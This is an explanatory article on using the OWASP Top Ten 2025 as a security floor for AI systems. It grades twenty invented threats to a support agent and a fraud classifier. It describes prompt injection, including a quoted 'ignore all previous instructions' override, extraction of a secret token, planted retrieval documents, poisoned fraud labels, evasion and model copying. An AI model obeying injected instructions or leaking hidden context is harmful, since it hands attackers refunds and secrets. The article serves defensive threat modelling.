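# The OWASP Top Ten as a security floor for AI systems, and what AI-specific overlays add

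## Threat modelling, the OWASP Top Ten and its use as a floor

The OWASP Top Ten is a list of ten kinds of security risk in web applications. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on software security, first published the list in 2003 and revises it every three or four years. The current edition, the eighth, dates from 2025. Developers learn from the list, testers use it as a starting point, and many organisations treat it as the minimum for any application. Organisations that build systems around machine-learning models often keep that minimum and add a second list, or a set of controls, specific to AI.

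A floor is a set of security requirements that every system must meet before anyone considers what is specific to that system. An overlay is a set of risks or controls added to a general security framework, or adapted from it, for one kind of system. Using the OWASP Top Ten as the floor and adding an AI overlay is attractive because security teams already know the Top Ten, so the AI part can stay short. Whether this works depends on what the overlay adds to the floor and whether anyone has tested that addition.

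Two hypothetical systems serve as examples. One is a customer-support agent, a language model that answers customers and can call tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. The other is a fraud classifier, a model that scores each card payment.

### Threat modelling

Before a team can judge whether a floor is high enough, it needs an account of what it is protecting. A threat model is such an account: it sets out what a system is, what can go wrong with it, what its owners do about that, and whether their measures suffice. Practitioners usually work through four questions that the security engineer Adam Shostack made popular. In paraphrase, they are:

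1. Which system is the team building or changing?
2. How could that system fail or come under attack?
3. Which countermeasures will the team take?
4. Was the team's work good enough?

The team members describe what they are working on by drawing the system's components, the data that moves between them, and the points where data from outsiders enters parts that the team trusts. They then list what can go wrong at each of those points. For each threat, they choose a countermeasure or accept the risk, and afterwards they check the result, for instance by attacking the system themselves.

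A published list like the Top Ten mainly helps a team identify what can go wrong, without having to rediscover what already went wrong in other people's applications. It doesn't help the team describe its own system, and the relevant threats depend on that description. In Stack Overflow's podcast interview *Making the OWASP top ten in the vibe code era* (2026), Tanya Janca, one of the 2025 edition's lead authors, illustrates this with a knock on the door in the middle of the night. One person grumbles about the lost sleep, while Janca expects a murderer because she has a different threat model.

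This section distinguishes between assets, threats, weaknesses, vulnerabilities and controls. An asset is something worth protecting, such as the customer records behind the support agent or the money that its refund tool can pay out. A threat is a way the asset could be harmed, such as a customer reading a stranger's orders. A weakness is a type of mistake that lets this happen, in this case failing to check who owns a record before showing it. A vulnerability is one occurrence of that mistake in one product, such as an order page that displays any order to anyone who edits the number in the address bar. A control is a measure that prevents, limits or detects the threat. It could be an ownership check, or an alarm that goes off when one account opens four hundred orders in a minute.

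MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, catalogues types of weakness in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A related catalogue, CVE, numbers individual vulnerabilities in particular products. In Janca's example, two people who run the same outdated version of Windows Server share a vulnerability. Two companies that each wrote their own web shop do not, although both may have made the same type of mistake. The Top Ten covers software that organisations write for themselves, so OWASP counts CWEs.

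### What an attacker can reach in an AI system

An AI system is also an ordinary application, with logins, a database and a web server. It has parts that a web shop lacks, and an attacker can reach several of them without breaking in.

- Training data are the examples from which developers derive the model's behaviour. Anyone who can add examples, or influence how people label them, can influence the model.
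- Weights are the numbers that training produces. Whoever copies the file has the model, and whoever replaces the file decides how the system behaves.
- The prompt is the text that a language model receives at run time. It usually joins the developer's instructions and the user's words in a single stretch of text.
- Retrieved documents are pages or records that the application looks up and pastes into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.
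- Memory is what an agent stores in one session and reads back in another.
- Tools are the functions that an agent can call: a search, a payment, an email.
- Output is the text or score that comes out, which other software may display, store or execute.

MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers prompt injection, in which a language model follows input text as an instruction, against the intent of the application's developer. The entry advises developers to treat any external source that may contain untrusted data as potentially malicious, and it mentions Wikipedia among the sources that such systems draw on. The severity of the consequences depends on how the model's output is used. A model that only writes text may produce a racial slur, while a code interpreter that receives a model's output may run an attacker's program. One of the observed cases MITRE lists is a library that used a language model to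 write database queries and draw the results. An attacker could alter the prompt so that the library ran arbitrary Python code instead of the drawing code.

The fraud classifier has fewer such parts than the agent: the training data, the weights, the input and the score. Its input is figures about a payment rather than a prompt, and it has no memory or tools.

### The ten categories and how OWASP chooses them

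OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks the categories in the order below. Each percentage is the average share of tested applications in which testers found one or more of the category's CWEs.

| Category | What goes wrong | OWASP's figures and remarks |
|---|---|---|
| A01 Broken Access Control | Users read or do things beyond their permissions. The category now includes server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server fetch an address of the attacker's choosing | 40 CWEs, 3.73% |
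| A02 Security Misconfiguration | Unsafe settings in the application or the software beneath it | 16 CWEs, 3.00%; up from fifth place |
| A03 Software Supply Chain Failures | Compromised or outdated components, build systems or distribution channels | 5 CWEs; fewest occurrences, highest average exploit and impact scores |
| A04 Cryptographic Failures | Weak or missing encryption of stored data or data in transit | 32 CWEs, 3.80% |
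| A05 Injection | Input from outside that an interpreter executes, as in SQL injection and cross-site scripting | 38 CWEs; the most CVE records |
| A06 Insecure Design | Faults in the plan of the application, which careful coding does not repair | Down from fourth place |
| A07 Authentication Failures | Weak password rules, default accounts, no defence against guessing | 36 CWEs |
| A08 Software or Data Integrity Failures | The application accepts code or data without verifying that it is genuine | Unchanged at eighth |
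| A09 Security Logging & Alerting Failures | An attack leaves no record, or raises no alarm | 5 CWEs; in the list by survey |
| A10 Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions | Errors that the application handles badly, for instance by letting a request through when a check fails | 24 CWEs; new |

The data come from the security industry. A dozen named organisations, among them Bugcrowd, Semgrep and Veracode, and several anonymous ones contributed results for more than 2.8 million applications. Some are small penetration-testing firms, which break into applications at the owner's request and share anonymised reports, as Janca told Stack Overflow. Others sell tools that read source code or probe a running application. For every weakness $w$, OWASP asked how many applications the contributor had tested in a given year, starting in 2021, and how many of them had it at all:

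$$\text{prevalence}(w) = \frac{\text{applications with at least one instance of } w}{\text{applications tested}}$$

An application with four instances of a flaw counts as much as one with 4,000, because a count of raw findings would mostly reflect whether a person or a scanner did the testing. A human tester tends to write a flaw down once, while a scanner reports every line on which it occurs.

OWASP then spent several months grouping the weaknesses into categories. It had about 30 CWEs to analyse in 2017, almost 400 in 2021 and 589 in 2025. It kept 248 of the 589, capped each category at 40, and chose root causes over symptoms where it could. MITRE's dictionary listed 968 CWEs at the time of release, so the ten categories cover about a quarter of them. To estimate severity, OWASP averaged the exploitability and technical impact scores in public CVE records, about 175,000 of which are mapped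 to a CWE. Prevalence alone does not determine the ranking, since Cryptographic Failures turned up slightly more often than Broken Access Control but ranks three places lower.

Twelve categories went into this ranking. OWASP filled eight places from the data and two from a survey of practitioners, which 221 people answered, according to the software company Kapernikov. Respondents again voted logging and alerting onto the list, and they overwhelmingly backed the wider supply chain category. Janca says the team asked the community because it lacked the data to fully support that category.

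The team used judgement at other points too. Janca objected that one candidate category, "poor code quality", described everything on the list and gave developers nothing they could act on. When the team split it up, poor error handling and applications' inability to stay up or recover were almost level in the data. Only one place was left, so the team chose error handling, arguing that fixing it would also fix most resilience problems, whereas fixing resilience would not fix most error handling problems.

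### Flaws that nobody tests for

If no contributor tests for a weakness, the numerator of the fraction is zero, however many applications have it. This matters a good deal for AI. OWASP acknowledges that its data are largely limited to what the industry can test for automatically, that new testing methods take weeks to years to reach tools, and that some important risks may never appear in the data. It fills two places in the list by survey to compensate.

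Supply chain failures illustrate the effect. They have the fewest occurrences of any category but the highest average scores for exploitability and impact. OWASP attributes the low count to the difficulty of testing. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), by a penetration tester at a security consultancy, supports that explanation, reporting that a standard web application test checks for outdated libraries but typically not the build and release process. The scope of that test did not grow when OWASP widened the category.

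Janca would like a different kind of evidence, the reports that companies write after a security incident. Those would show which attacks succeed, and whether a developer, a third-party component or an AI assistant introduced the flaw. She does not expect to get many. When she asked an audience of application security specialists whether they were having software security incidents, perhaps a third raised their hands, and she suspects that the rest had not noticed theirs.

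An attack on a model could have entered the 2025 list only if contributors tested for it across many applications or practitioners voted it into one of the survey's two places. Contributors had little time to test for prompt injection on a large scale, because MITRE added the weakness to its catalogue only in November 2024. The test is also hard to automate. A language model may answer the same input differently each time, so MITRE advises running each test case several times, and again whenever the model changes. The absence of attacks on models from the Top Ten is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

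### How an awareness document became a floor

OWASP has made more modest claims for the list over the years. According to NVISO, the Top Ten was originally meant to identify vulnerabilities that needed immediate repair. By 2007, Andrew van der Stock, who wrote that year's edition and is now OWASP's executive director, had put a notice at the front saying that the document was not a standard and that readers should not use it as one. Readers used it as one anyway, which he attributed to the list's approachability when speaking to Pivot Point Security (2020). He said it has only ten items, at least in theory, and people conclude that those ten are all they need.

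In its guidance for the 2021 edition, OWASP describes the Top Ten as primarily an awareness document and says that, for anyone who wants to code or test by it, the list is "the bare minimum and just a starting point". NVISO finds that OWASP takes the same position on the 2025 edition. One reason is that the list describes risks, and testers cannot check for every risk. A scanner cannot establish that a design is sound, for example, and finding out whether logging works requires interviewing staff and looking at how they responded to real incidents. OWASP believes no tool can cover the whole Top Ten, so it discourages vendors from claiming that theirs does.

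Organisations have nonetheless used the list as a floor, and OWASP concedes in the same guidance that they have treated it as a de facto standard since 2003. Reflectiz's *OWASP Top Ten 2025* describes it as a common baseline for compliance checks and security audits that also influences procurement and the questionnaires buyers send to suppliers. Reflectiz is a security vendor describing its own market, but other documents are consistent with its account. MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)*, which arranges the CWEs by category, recommends that customers use it to hold development teams to "minimum expectations for secure code". Secure Controls Framework's 52-page *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) links each category to entries in a general catalogue of controls. Broken Access Control, for example, is linked to controls on configuration and continuous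 monitoring. An auditor can use such a table to treat a category as a requirement, regardless of what OWASP intended.

OWASP's own advice leaves some room for using the Top Ten as a floor. OWASP offers the list in its Developer Guide as a starting point for testing, and invites readers to use it in any way that promotes application security. A company that writes the Top Ten into a supplier contract could fairly say that it is using the list in such a way.

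OWASP recommends a different document for verification, the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS). arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* explains that it consists of concrete requirements that a team can use directly in code reviews, tests and purchasing. Version 5.0.0 came out in May 2025. OWASP's guidance compares the two documents for each use. For a coding standard, a code review or a penetration test, it rates the 2021 Top Ten as the bare minimum and endorses the ASVS without qualification. For architecture, unit tests and supply chain security, it rates the Top Ten as only occasionally suitable. Van der Stock's interviewer described the Top Ten as a list of things to avoid and the ASVS as a list of things to do. Van der Stock advises organisations that have already made a start to put the Top Ten aside, begin with Level 1 of the ASVS, and work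 up.

A company's claim to meet the Top Ten may rest on weaker evidence than it suggests. The evidence may be a penetration test by outsiders without access to source code or servers, which NVISO treats as the normal case. Such a test is good at finding broken access control, injection and authentication failures. It finds some misconfigurations and cryptographic failures, such as unencrypted connections, but misses others, such as passwords in the source code. It usually finds errors in the handling of exceptional conditions only by accident. Insecure design and poor logging fall outside its usual scope. The test also comes too late for design flaws, so NVISO recommends threat modelling or an architecture review much earlier. The NVISO author considers it ill-advised to order or sell a test "according to the Top 10", and NVISO bases its own assessments on the ASVS.

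The Top Ten is still a reasonable floor, but two organisations can both report that they meet it after doing very different amounts of work. People who write an overlay for AI may therefore assume more underlying security work than an organisation has done.

### What the 2025 edition contains on AI

The 2025 edition covers AI outside the ten, in a supplementary entry among its next steps, X03:2025 "Inappropriate Trust in AI Generated Code ('Vibe Coding')". In the news report *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, Janca explains that the entry is outside the ten because the team had no data showing that AI-generated code causes significantly more risk than human-written code, but community feedback and professional experience persuaded the team that a section would be prudent. She advises developers to read and fully understand such code before they commit it.

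X03 covers software that an AI system has helped to write, which may be a payroll application that contains no model. It does not cover attacks on a model through its prompt or training data, so a company could follow all of X03's advice without making its support agent any harder to manipulate.

MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A05:2025* lists 37 weaknesses under Injection, none of which concerns prompts to language models, although prompt injection seems to fit the category's principle of input that a machine takes for a command. The list includes injection into SQL, LDAP and XPath queries, and some weaknesses that seem out of place, such as a public variable that lacks a "final" modifier. It reflects the release candidate and has one fewer entry than OWASP's own figure.

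The 37 entries in A05 cover databases, web pages and XML, but none describes a model that confuses a customer's message with its instructions. Prompt injection could still be read into the category, because MITRE files it as a child of command injection (CWE-77), which is a member of A05. Improper input validation (CWE-20) is also a member, and it is broad enough to include almost anything. But A05 lists operating-system command injection separately, even though it is another child of CWE-77, and this would be pointless if the parent already covered all its children. The MITRE catalogue from which OWASP built the list does contain AI weaknesses, which MITRE collects in a separate view. OWASP covers prompt injection in a separate publication, the LLM Top 10, where it is the first entry.

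Broad categories make this kind of dispute likely. By NVISO's count, OWASP has added twelve categories over the list's history and removed only seven. It made room by merging categories, moving cross-site scripting into Injection in 2021 and server-side request forgery into Broken Access Control in 2025. As a category gets wider, it becomes easier to claim that a new attack falls under it, but developers learn less from that claim about what to do.

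### Three grades of coverage

Saying that a framework covers a threat can thus mean very little or a great deal, so it helps to grade the coverage. Coverage is named if the framework has a category for the threat, controlled if it prescribes a specific control, and demonstrated if tests show that the control reduces the threat. Any threat that remains after a team has applied the floor, with or without an overlay, is a residual threat.

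The first entry in the LLM Top 10 is an example of named coverage, because a team that reads the list learns that prompt injection exists and has to go into the threat model. MITRE's entry on prompt injection includes a small program that can illustrate the other grades. The program asks the user for two CWE numbers, inserts them into a sentence, and has a language model explain the difference between them. When an attacker types a number followed by an order to ignore all previous instructions and write a poem in the style of a pirate, the model writes the poem. MITRE suggests that the program accept only inputs that consist of "CWE-" and digits. This is controlled coverage, since it specifies exactly what the developer should build.

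To demonstrate it, the developer would run the attack on both versions. The original program returns the pirate verse. The corrected one stops with an error before any text reaches the model, and it will reject every other plain-English instruction too, because it accepts only "CWE-" followed by a number.

A second program in the same entry shows how easily a control can be mistaken for a demonstration that it works. A joke-telling agent has a secret token in its instructions and reveals it when a user asks. MITRE proposes adding instructions that tell the model to refuse, and states that these significantly mitigate the risk. The only evidence it gives is one sample question and one polite refusal. Elsewhere in the entry, MITRE warns that only thorough testing and continuous monitoring can confirm that a dangerous behaviour is gone, and adds that a safer design would keep secrets out of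 the instructions. With only this example as evidence, the extra instructions count as controlled coverage at most.

Even a good demonstration holds only for its own setting. The check on CWE numbers works because the program does not need free text. The support agent has to accept whatever a customer writes, so its developers need a different control for those messages.

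## Applying the Top Ten to a support agent and a fraud classifier

Listing threats to the support agent and the fraud classifier requires more detail about both systems. The systems and the twenty threats below are invented. The list illustrates a method and is not a sample of real attacks, and a different twenty would give different totals.

### The two systems

The support agent answers customers of an online shop, who write by email or log in to use a chat window. For each message, the application searches the company's documents in a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning, and fetches notes the agent saved during earlier conversations. It combines the message, passages and notes into one prompt and sends it to a language model. The model can write a reply, which appears on a web page, or call its order-lookup and refund tools.

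A company that processes card payments runs the classifier. A shop's checkout sends the details of each payment to a scoring interface, which returns a number between 0 and 1, and the company blocks payments that score too high. Every week the company retrains the model on recent payments, labeling them as fraud if a customer reported them as fraudulent and as honest otherwise.

### A strict reading

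The ten categories are so broad that almost any threat can be made to fit one, so the grading needs a rule. On a strict reading, the floor covers a threat if a category includes a specific weakness that describes the mistake, and fixing that weakness would stop the threat. The floor partly covers a threat if the fix would stop some versions of it or limit the damage. It misses a threat if the only link is a resemblance or a shared abstract ancestor in the CWE catalogue, or if the fix would break the system.

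This rule requires roughly the controlled coverage described in the previous section. Demonstrated coverage is impossible here because there is no system to attack.

| | Threat | Category | Grounds | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | **Support agent** | | | |
| 1 | Order lookup without a per-record access check | A01 | Missing authorization | Covered |
| 2 | Replayed session on the refund interface | A07 | The interface mistakes the attacker for the customer | Covered |
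| 3 | Vector-database console open to the internet | A01 | Resource exposed to the wrong sphere | Covered |
| 4 | Model output that runs as a script in a browser | A05 | Cross-site scripting | Covered |
| 5 | Malicious package or model file | A03, A08 | Compromised component; unsafe loading of data | Covered |
| 6 | Refund ordered by text hidden in an email | Nearest: A05 | Prompt injection is not on the category's list | Missed |
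| 7 | Refund tool with more authority than the user | A01, A06 | Confused deputy; privilege management | Partly |
| 8 | Planted document in the retrieval store | A01, A08 | Limits who can write, not what the text does | Partly |
| 9 | Extraction of hidden context | A01 | Exposure of sensitive information | Partly |
| 10 | Confident false statement of policy | Nearest: A06 | Resembles one entry by title only | Missed |
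| 11 | Runaway token cost | A06 | Control of interaction frequency | Partly |
| 12 | Injected instruction kept in memory | Nearest: A06 | Trust boundary violation, without a usable repair | Missed |
| | **Fraud classifier** | | | |
| 13 | Stolen credentials to the training store | A07 | Weak authentication | Covered |
| 14 | Unlogged changes to training data | A09 | No record and no alarm | Covered |
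| 15 | Tampered dependency in the training pipeline | A03 | Compromised component or build system | Covered |
| 16 | False fraud reports that shift the labels | Nearest: A08 | Integrity checks pass | Missed |
| 17 | Transactions shaped to score low | Nearest: A06 | Untrusted input in a security decision, without a usable repair | Missed |
| 18 | Copying the model by queries | Nearest: A06 | Each query is permitted | Missed |
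| 19 | Inferring who was in the training data | Nearest: A01 | Nobody opens a record | Missed |
| 20 | Approval by default when scoring times out | A10 | Failing open | Covered |

The floor covers nine threats, partly covers four and misses seven. Several of these grades are open to dispute.

### Nine ordinary software faults

The order lookup (1) is a good argument for having a security floor. The agent serves every customer, so its database account can read every order, and a check on that account always passes. MITRE describes the same problem in a medical database, which may restrict records to one database user even though each record is meant only for the patient and the patient's doctor. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025* lists the fault as missing authorization (CWE-862) and, where the user supplies the record number, as authorization bypass through a user-controlled key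 (CWE-639). The shop can fix it by having the application set the customer number before the model runs, so that the lookup tool refuses requests for other customers' orders. This works whatever an attacker gets the model to do.

The script in the browser (4) has an equally old fix, which is to encode the model's reply for HTML before displaying it. Without that encoding, a customer can persuade the model to put a script in its reply, and the script runs in the browser of the employee who opens the conversation. A05 lists both cross-site scripting (CWE-79) and improper encoding of output (CWE-116). MITRE's catalogue entry on prompt injection, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, includes the same control in its sample program for comparing two CWEs. An attacker can still make that program return a pirate poem, but the browser displays any reply as plain text.

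The open database console (3) fits better under A01 than under Security Misconfiguration (A02), where most practitioners would file it. A01 includes exposure of a resource to the wrong sphere (CWE-668) and exposed dangerous functions (CWE-749). NVISO does count unnecessary open ports and default pages as misconfigurations, and finds them easy to spot from outside. But most of the entries in MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A02:2025* are narrow, such as cookies without a particular flag or debug settings in Microsoft's ASP.NET framework. The only one broad enough for a console is CWE-16, "Configuration", which MITRE classes as a category, not a weakness. Moving the threat to A01 doesn't change its grade.

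The malicious package or model file (5) covers two threats. A package with hidden malware belongs to A03. A malicious model file belongs to A08 if it uses a format, such as Python's pickle, that can execute instructions while the program loads the file. This is deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502), which NVISO calls the main case that testers meet in A08. OWASP separates the two categories by level: A03 concerns the whole system of dependencies, build tools and distribution, while A08 concerns checking individual pieces of software and data. The grade holds only for a file that attacks the computer. If somebody has trained the model to misbehave, the file loads without harming the computer, and a checksum confirms only that it is the file its publisher released.

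The tampered pipeline dependency (15) is the same kind of fault in the classifier's weekly retraining. Two auditors might still put it in different categories, because OWASP's *A08:2021* (2021) included automated build and release pipelines, while the 2025 edition puts compromised build systems in A03.

Stolen credentials (13) are harder to place, because the theft is an event and the categories describe faults. If the thief guessed a weak password, the fault belongs to A07. If the password was in a configuration file, it is CWE-260 in A02, and if the company stored passwords in plain text, it is CWE-256 in A06. All three categories are on the floor, so the grade is more certain than the category. A07 is the best single choice, because a training store that requires only a password authenticates people poorly, however the password leaked. The replayed session (2) is easier to place. NVISO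 associates A07 with the question "Who are you?" and A01 with "What can you access?", and a refund interface that accepts a captured session misidentifies the user, which is an A07 fault. Sessions that expire quickly and a fresh confirmation for each refund would stop the attack.

Addressing unlogged changes to the training data (14) under A09 means recording who changed which label and raising an alarm when the changes look unusual. OWASP says that good logging without alerting has minimal value for identifying incidents. With weekly retraining, an alarm comes too late for the next training run if nobody reads it before that run starts.

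The approval on timeout (20) is the clearest match, because OWASP's description of A10 names "failing open". The unofficial guide *A10/Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions* lists CWE-636, not failing securely, among the category's key weaknesses and recommends reviewing every error handler around a security control to check that it denies by default. Changing the timeout branch to decline every payment would turn away honest customers whenever the scoring service was slow, so a payment company may prefer to apply a few fixed rules there, such as declining only large payments.

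None of these nine faults is unusual in an AI product. MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* lists thirteen weaknesses that are not specific to AI. Ten of them belong to A01, A05 or A06, and an eleventh, unsafe deserialization, belongs to A08. MITRE adds that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities stem from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. For a rough sense of scale, *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by the security vendor Trend Micro, counts 1,243 published vulnerabilities in language-model tools and applications, where code injection, server-side request forgery and path traversal dominate. By comparison, the public database behind GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* linked 19 vulnerabilities to prompt injection.

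These counts are a poor measure of how often each attack happens. The prompt injection entry is new, and vulnerability records cover distributed products, so a flaw in the shop's own agent would probably never be recorded. The counts do show that a team that skipped the Top Ten to focus on attacks on models would miss a large share of the recorded vulnerabilities.

### Four partial matches

The Top Ten comes closest to fully covering the refund tool with too much authority (7). A06 lists incorrect privilege assignment (CWE-266) and improper privilege management (CWE-269). A01 lists the "confused deputy" (CWE-441), a program that passes on a request without preserving its source, so the request appears to be the program's own. A team that worked through these entries would cap the refund amount and check each refund against the customer's own orders.

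Two gaps remain. The agent needs the power to refund any customer, so in a sense nobody assigned its privileges incorrectly, and they are excessive only relative to those of the person writing to it. When that person writes by email, there is also no login to check, only a sender address that is easy to forge. MITRE's definition of the confused deputy also requires the program to forward the request to an actor outside its control, which happens when a shop uses a separate payment company but not when it pays refunds itself. Even with these gaps, an assessor who graded this threat as covered would be nearly right.

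Whether the Top Ten covers the planted document (8) depends on how it got into the document store. A01 applies if an outsider wrote to the store without permission, and A08 applies if the application accepted altered data without checking it. But if the document was a product review or customer attachment that the shop indexes, its author had permission to submit it and it arrived intact, so the shop has no reason to reject it under either category.

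Extraction of hidden context (9) means getting the model to reveal text in its prompt that the user should not see. A01 lists exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) and of private personal information (CWE-359). A developer who addresses these will remove passwords and other customers' details from the prompt, which prevents the worst outcomes. Some confidential text has to stay, such as the limit below which the agent may issue refunds without approval. An access check cannot protect this text, because the model uses the whole prompt to write its answer.

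Runaway token cost (11) gets its partial grade from one entry in A06, improper control of interaction frequency (CWE-799), which leads naturally to a limit on messages per customer. The limit counts messages, while the model's provider charges by the token, a fragment of text. Suppose that each step of a task adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, and that the agent rereads the whole conversation at every step. After $n$ steps the model has read

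$$2000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 1000\,n(n+1)$$

tokens. A single message that sends the agent into a loop of fifty steps therefore costs 2.55 million tokens, and a limit of one message a minute does nothing to prevent it. A cap on steps or spending per task would. A02 contains a close relative of the problem, XML entity expansion (CWE-776), in which a small document unfolds into an enormous one, but the entry applies only to XML. OWASP's preference for root causes may explain why there is no general category for exhausting a system's resources, since it gives denial of service as an example of a symptom.

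### Seven misses

The floor appears to do better on the remaining seven threats, because for some of them the lists contain an entry that seems to describe the threat exactly. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A06:2025* includes "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision" (CWE-807), which is a fair description of a fraud classifier. The fraudster chooses the amount, the shop and the hour, and the model bases its decision on those choices, so the fraudster can look for a combination that scores low (17).

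A web shop can fix this by no longer relying on the input. For example, it can take an item's price from its own database and ignore the price in the order form. The payment company can do a little of this by counting a card's recent payments itself. But it cannot ignore the amount or the shop receiving the money, because without the details the payer chooses, the classifier would have very little information about the payment.

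The agent has the same difficulty. A06 also lists trust boundary violation (CWE-501), the mixing of trusted and untrusted data in one place, and every prompt that contains a customer's email mixes the two. The agent has to read the email to answer it, so the developer cannot simply keep the hidden refund instruction (6) out of the prompt. For the instruction kept in memory (12), the developer can at least store outside text separately, but the separation ends when the application pastes the notes into the next prompt. The Top Ten contains no advice for systems like these two, which customers pay for to make decisions using untrusted input, a practice that would be a mistake in most web applications.

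Giving credit for the refund email under the confused deputy problem, as for the overpowered refund tool, would count the same control twice. Limits on the tool reduce how much money an injected instruction can cost, which is why threat 7 gets partial credit, but they don't make the model less likely to follow the instruction.

Adding prompt injection to A05 would not help much either. MITRE warns in its classification notes that its entry for prompt injection may be the wrong one when an application builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, as can happen with indirect prompt injection, because the root cause may be a different weakness. An instruction hidden in a stranger's email is arguably an example.

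A08 concerns data integrity, but it does not cover false fraud reports (16). Real customers submit these reports through the proper form, and the reports reach the training store unaltered, so every integrity check passes. OWASP's description of the category does not address whether the data is true.

The false statement of policy (10) involves no attacker. The agent tells a customer that the shop accepts returns for ninety days when the limit is thirty. A06 includes "User Interface (UI) Misrepresentation of Critical Information" (CWE-451), but that entry covers interfaces that hide or disguise information such as the true source of a message. Fixing every such fault would not stop the agent from inventing a returns policy.

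The grades for the last two threats are the hardest to defend. An attacker can copy the model (18) by sending it many payments and training a substitute on the scores. The entry on interaction frequency earned partial credit for the token bill but not for this threat. One reason is that a large shop legitimately sends thousands of payments an hour, so an attacker can stay below that rate and take longer. Every blocked message reduces the token bill, whereas a blocked query may only delay the copy. Similarly, exposure of private information earned partial credit for the hidden context but not for inferring who was in the training data (19). A developer can remove a secret from a prompt, but an attacker making these inferences opens no record and uses only scores that the interface is supposed to return.

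These answers are reasonable but hardly conclusive. An assessor who gave partial credit for both would still report nine covered, with six partly covered and five missed.

OWASP builds its categories from MITRE's CWE catalogue, which has gaps in its coverage of AI. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, published in April 2026, has only four entries: prompt injection, poor handling of adversarial inputs, poor validation of generated output, and insecure settings for running a model. It has no entry for corrupting training data, copying a model or inferring who was in its training data, although the US standards institute NIST (2025) treats all three as established types of attack. MITRE explains that it is still difficult to distinguish attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. Until MITRE identifies the weaknesses behind these three attacks, contributors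 to the Top Ten have no specific CWE under which to report them.

Shaped transactions have an entry in MITRE's catalogue, *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism* (CWE-1039). It lists controls such as training the model on manipulated examples and returning less precise scores. CWE-1039 descends from Protection Mechanism Failure (CWE-693), which is a member of A06, so A06 could be read generously as covering it. But CWE-693 is a pillar, MITRE's term for its most abstract type of entry, and an engineer who consulted A06 would find neither control mentioned. The same argument from inheritance could be extended much further.

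### How Insecure Design covers all twenty

Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* defines A06 as "missing or ineffective control design". Read loosely, this definition covers every successful attack, because either no control was in place or the existing one failed, and both can be traced back to the design.

The open database console can be described as a design failure because nobody designed a login for it. So can the classifier's learning from false reports, because nobody designed a way to check them, and the agent's misstating the returns policy, because no designed control compares its answers with the real one. Describing the other seventeen threats the same way raises the Top Ten's score from nine to twenty without any change to either system.

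Classifying the threats by CWE number gives the same result. Of the 39 CWEs in A06, one is a pillar, the most abstract level, and fourteen are classes, the next level down. One of those classes, "Violation of Secure Design Principles" (CWE-657), could probably cover every threat in the table.

Suppose the engineer who maintains the classifier gets two tickets. The first reads "A10, failing open: payments go through when scoring times out". She finds the timeout branch and changes it. The second reads "A06, insecure design: customers can file false fraud reports". The team knew customers could do this before it consulted the Top Ten. She might delay new labels for a month, give less weight to reports from new accounts, or hold back a retraining run when the share of fraud jumps, but the A06 category doesn't help her think of these options or choose between them.

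The usual remedy for A06, threat modelling, doesn't help her either, because the twenty threats came from the team's existing threat model. OWASP attributes the category's fall in the ranking partly to the industry's progress in threat modelling, so A06 is useful advice for a team that has never made a threat model.

OWASP tries to limit the insecure design category, A06. It distinguishes insecure design from insecure implementation and, as the study page *Insecure Design* repeats, says that insecure design is not the source of all the other Top Ten risks. If the plan called for encoding the model's replies and a programmer forgot, the script in the browser is an implementation fault and falls outside A06. If the plan didn't mention encoding, the same missing line of code is a design fault. NVISO observes that an outside tester often cannot tell which it was. The category's own list also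 blurs the distinction, since it includes the use of a potentially dangerous function (CWE-676) and calling System.exit() in one Java framework, a bad practice (CWE-382).

The distinction also doesn't help with most of the seven missed threats. Retraining on customers' reports and putting emails into a prompt are plainly design decisions, so A06 does cover the problems they cause, but that claim is too easy to make to be useful.

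A06 is the extreme case, but other categories are also broad. NVISO finds that half of the ten categories contain more than 30 CWEs each and describes them as "very broad catch-all terms". Nordic APIs' *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Key Security Risks for APIs and Applications* calls Injection "somewhat bloated and heterogeneous" because it ranges from common, minor faults to rare ones that can ruin a company. Breadth can also affect the frequency figures. Wenz, in *Awareness for Web Security*, attributes the frequency of Broken Access Control to the large number of CWEs in it.

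OWASP uses broad categories partly because some weaknesses exist only in certain programming languages, so a list of ten single CWEs would leave many developers with entries that don't apply to them. Different testers also file the same fault under different CWE numbers, which a broad category can group together. OWASP considers some overlap practically unavoidable with only ten categories. These choices are sensible for teaching and collecting data, but they become a problem when somebody uses a category as evidence that a particular threat has been dealt with.

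MITRE prohibits using any of the Top Ten categories in its catalogue to classify real vulnerabilities, and directs users to the member weaknesses instead. It also notes that OWASP's lists contain pillars and even other categories, and plans to work with OWASP on better lists. If a supplier claims that the Top Ten covers an AI system, a buyer can likewise ask for the CWE and the repair for each threat. For the approval on timeout, the supplier can cite CWE-636 and a changed error handler. The Top Ten offers no CWE or repair for the false fraud reports.

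## Attacks on models that the Top Ten does not describe

False fraud reports succeed because the payment company's model learns from whatever labels it receives. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), often cited as AI 100-2, sets out NIST's taxonomy of such attacks. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary security taxonomies. Teams that combine a security floor with an AI overlay divide the work in much the same way.

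Five of its attacks matter most for the support agent and the fraud classifier.

| Attack | NIST identifier | What the attacker controls | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | NISTAML.022; .025 for attackers who can only send queries | The input to a finished model | A wrong prediction |
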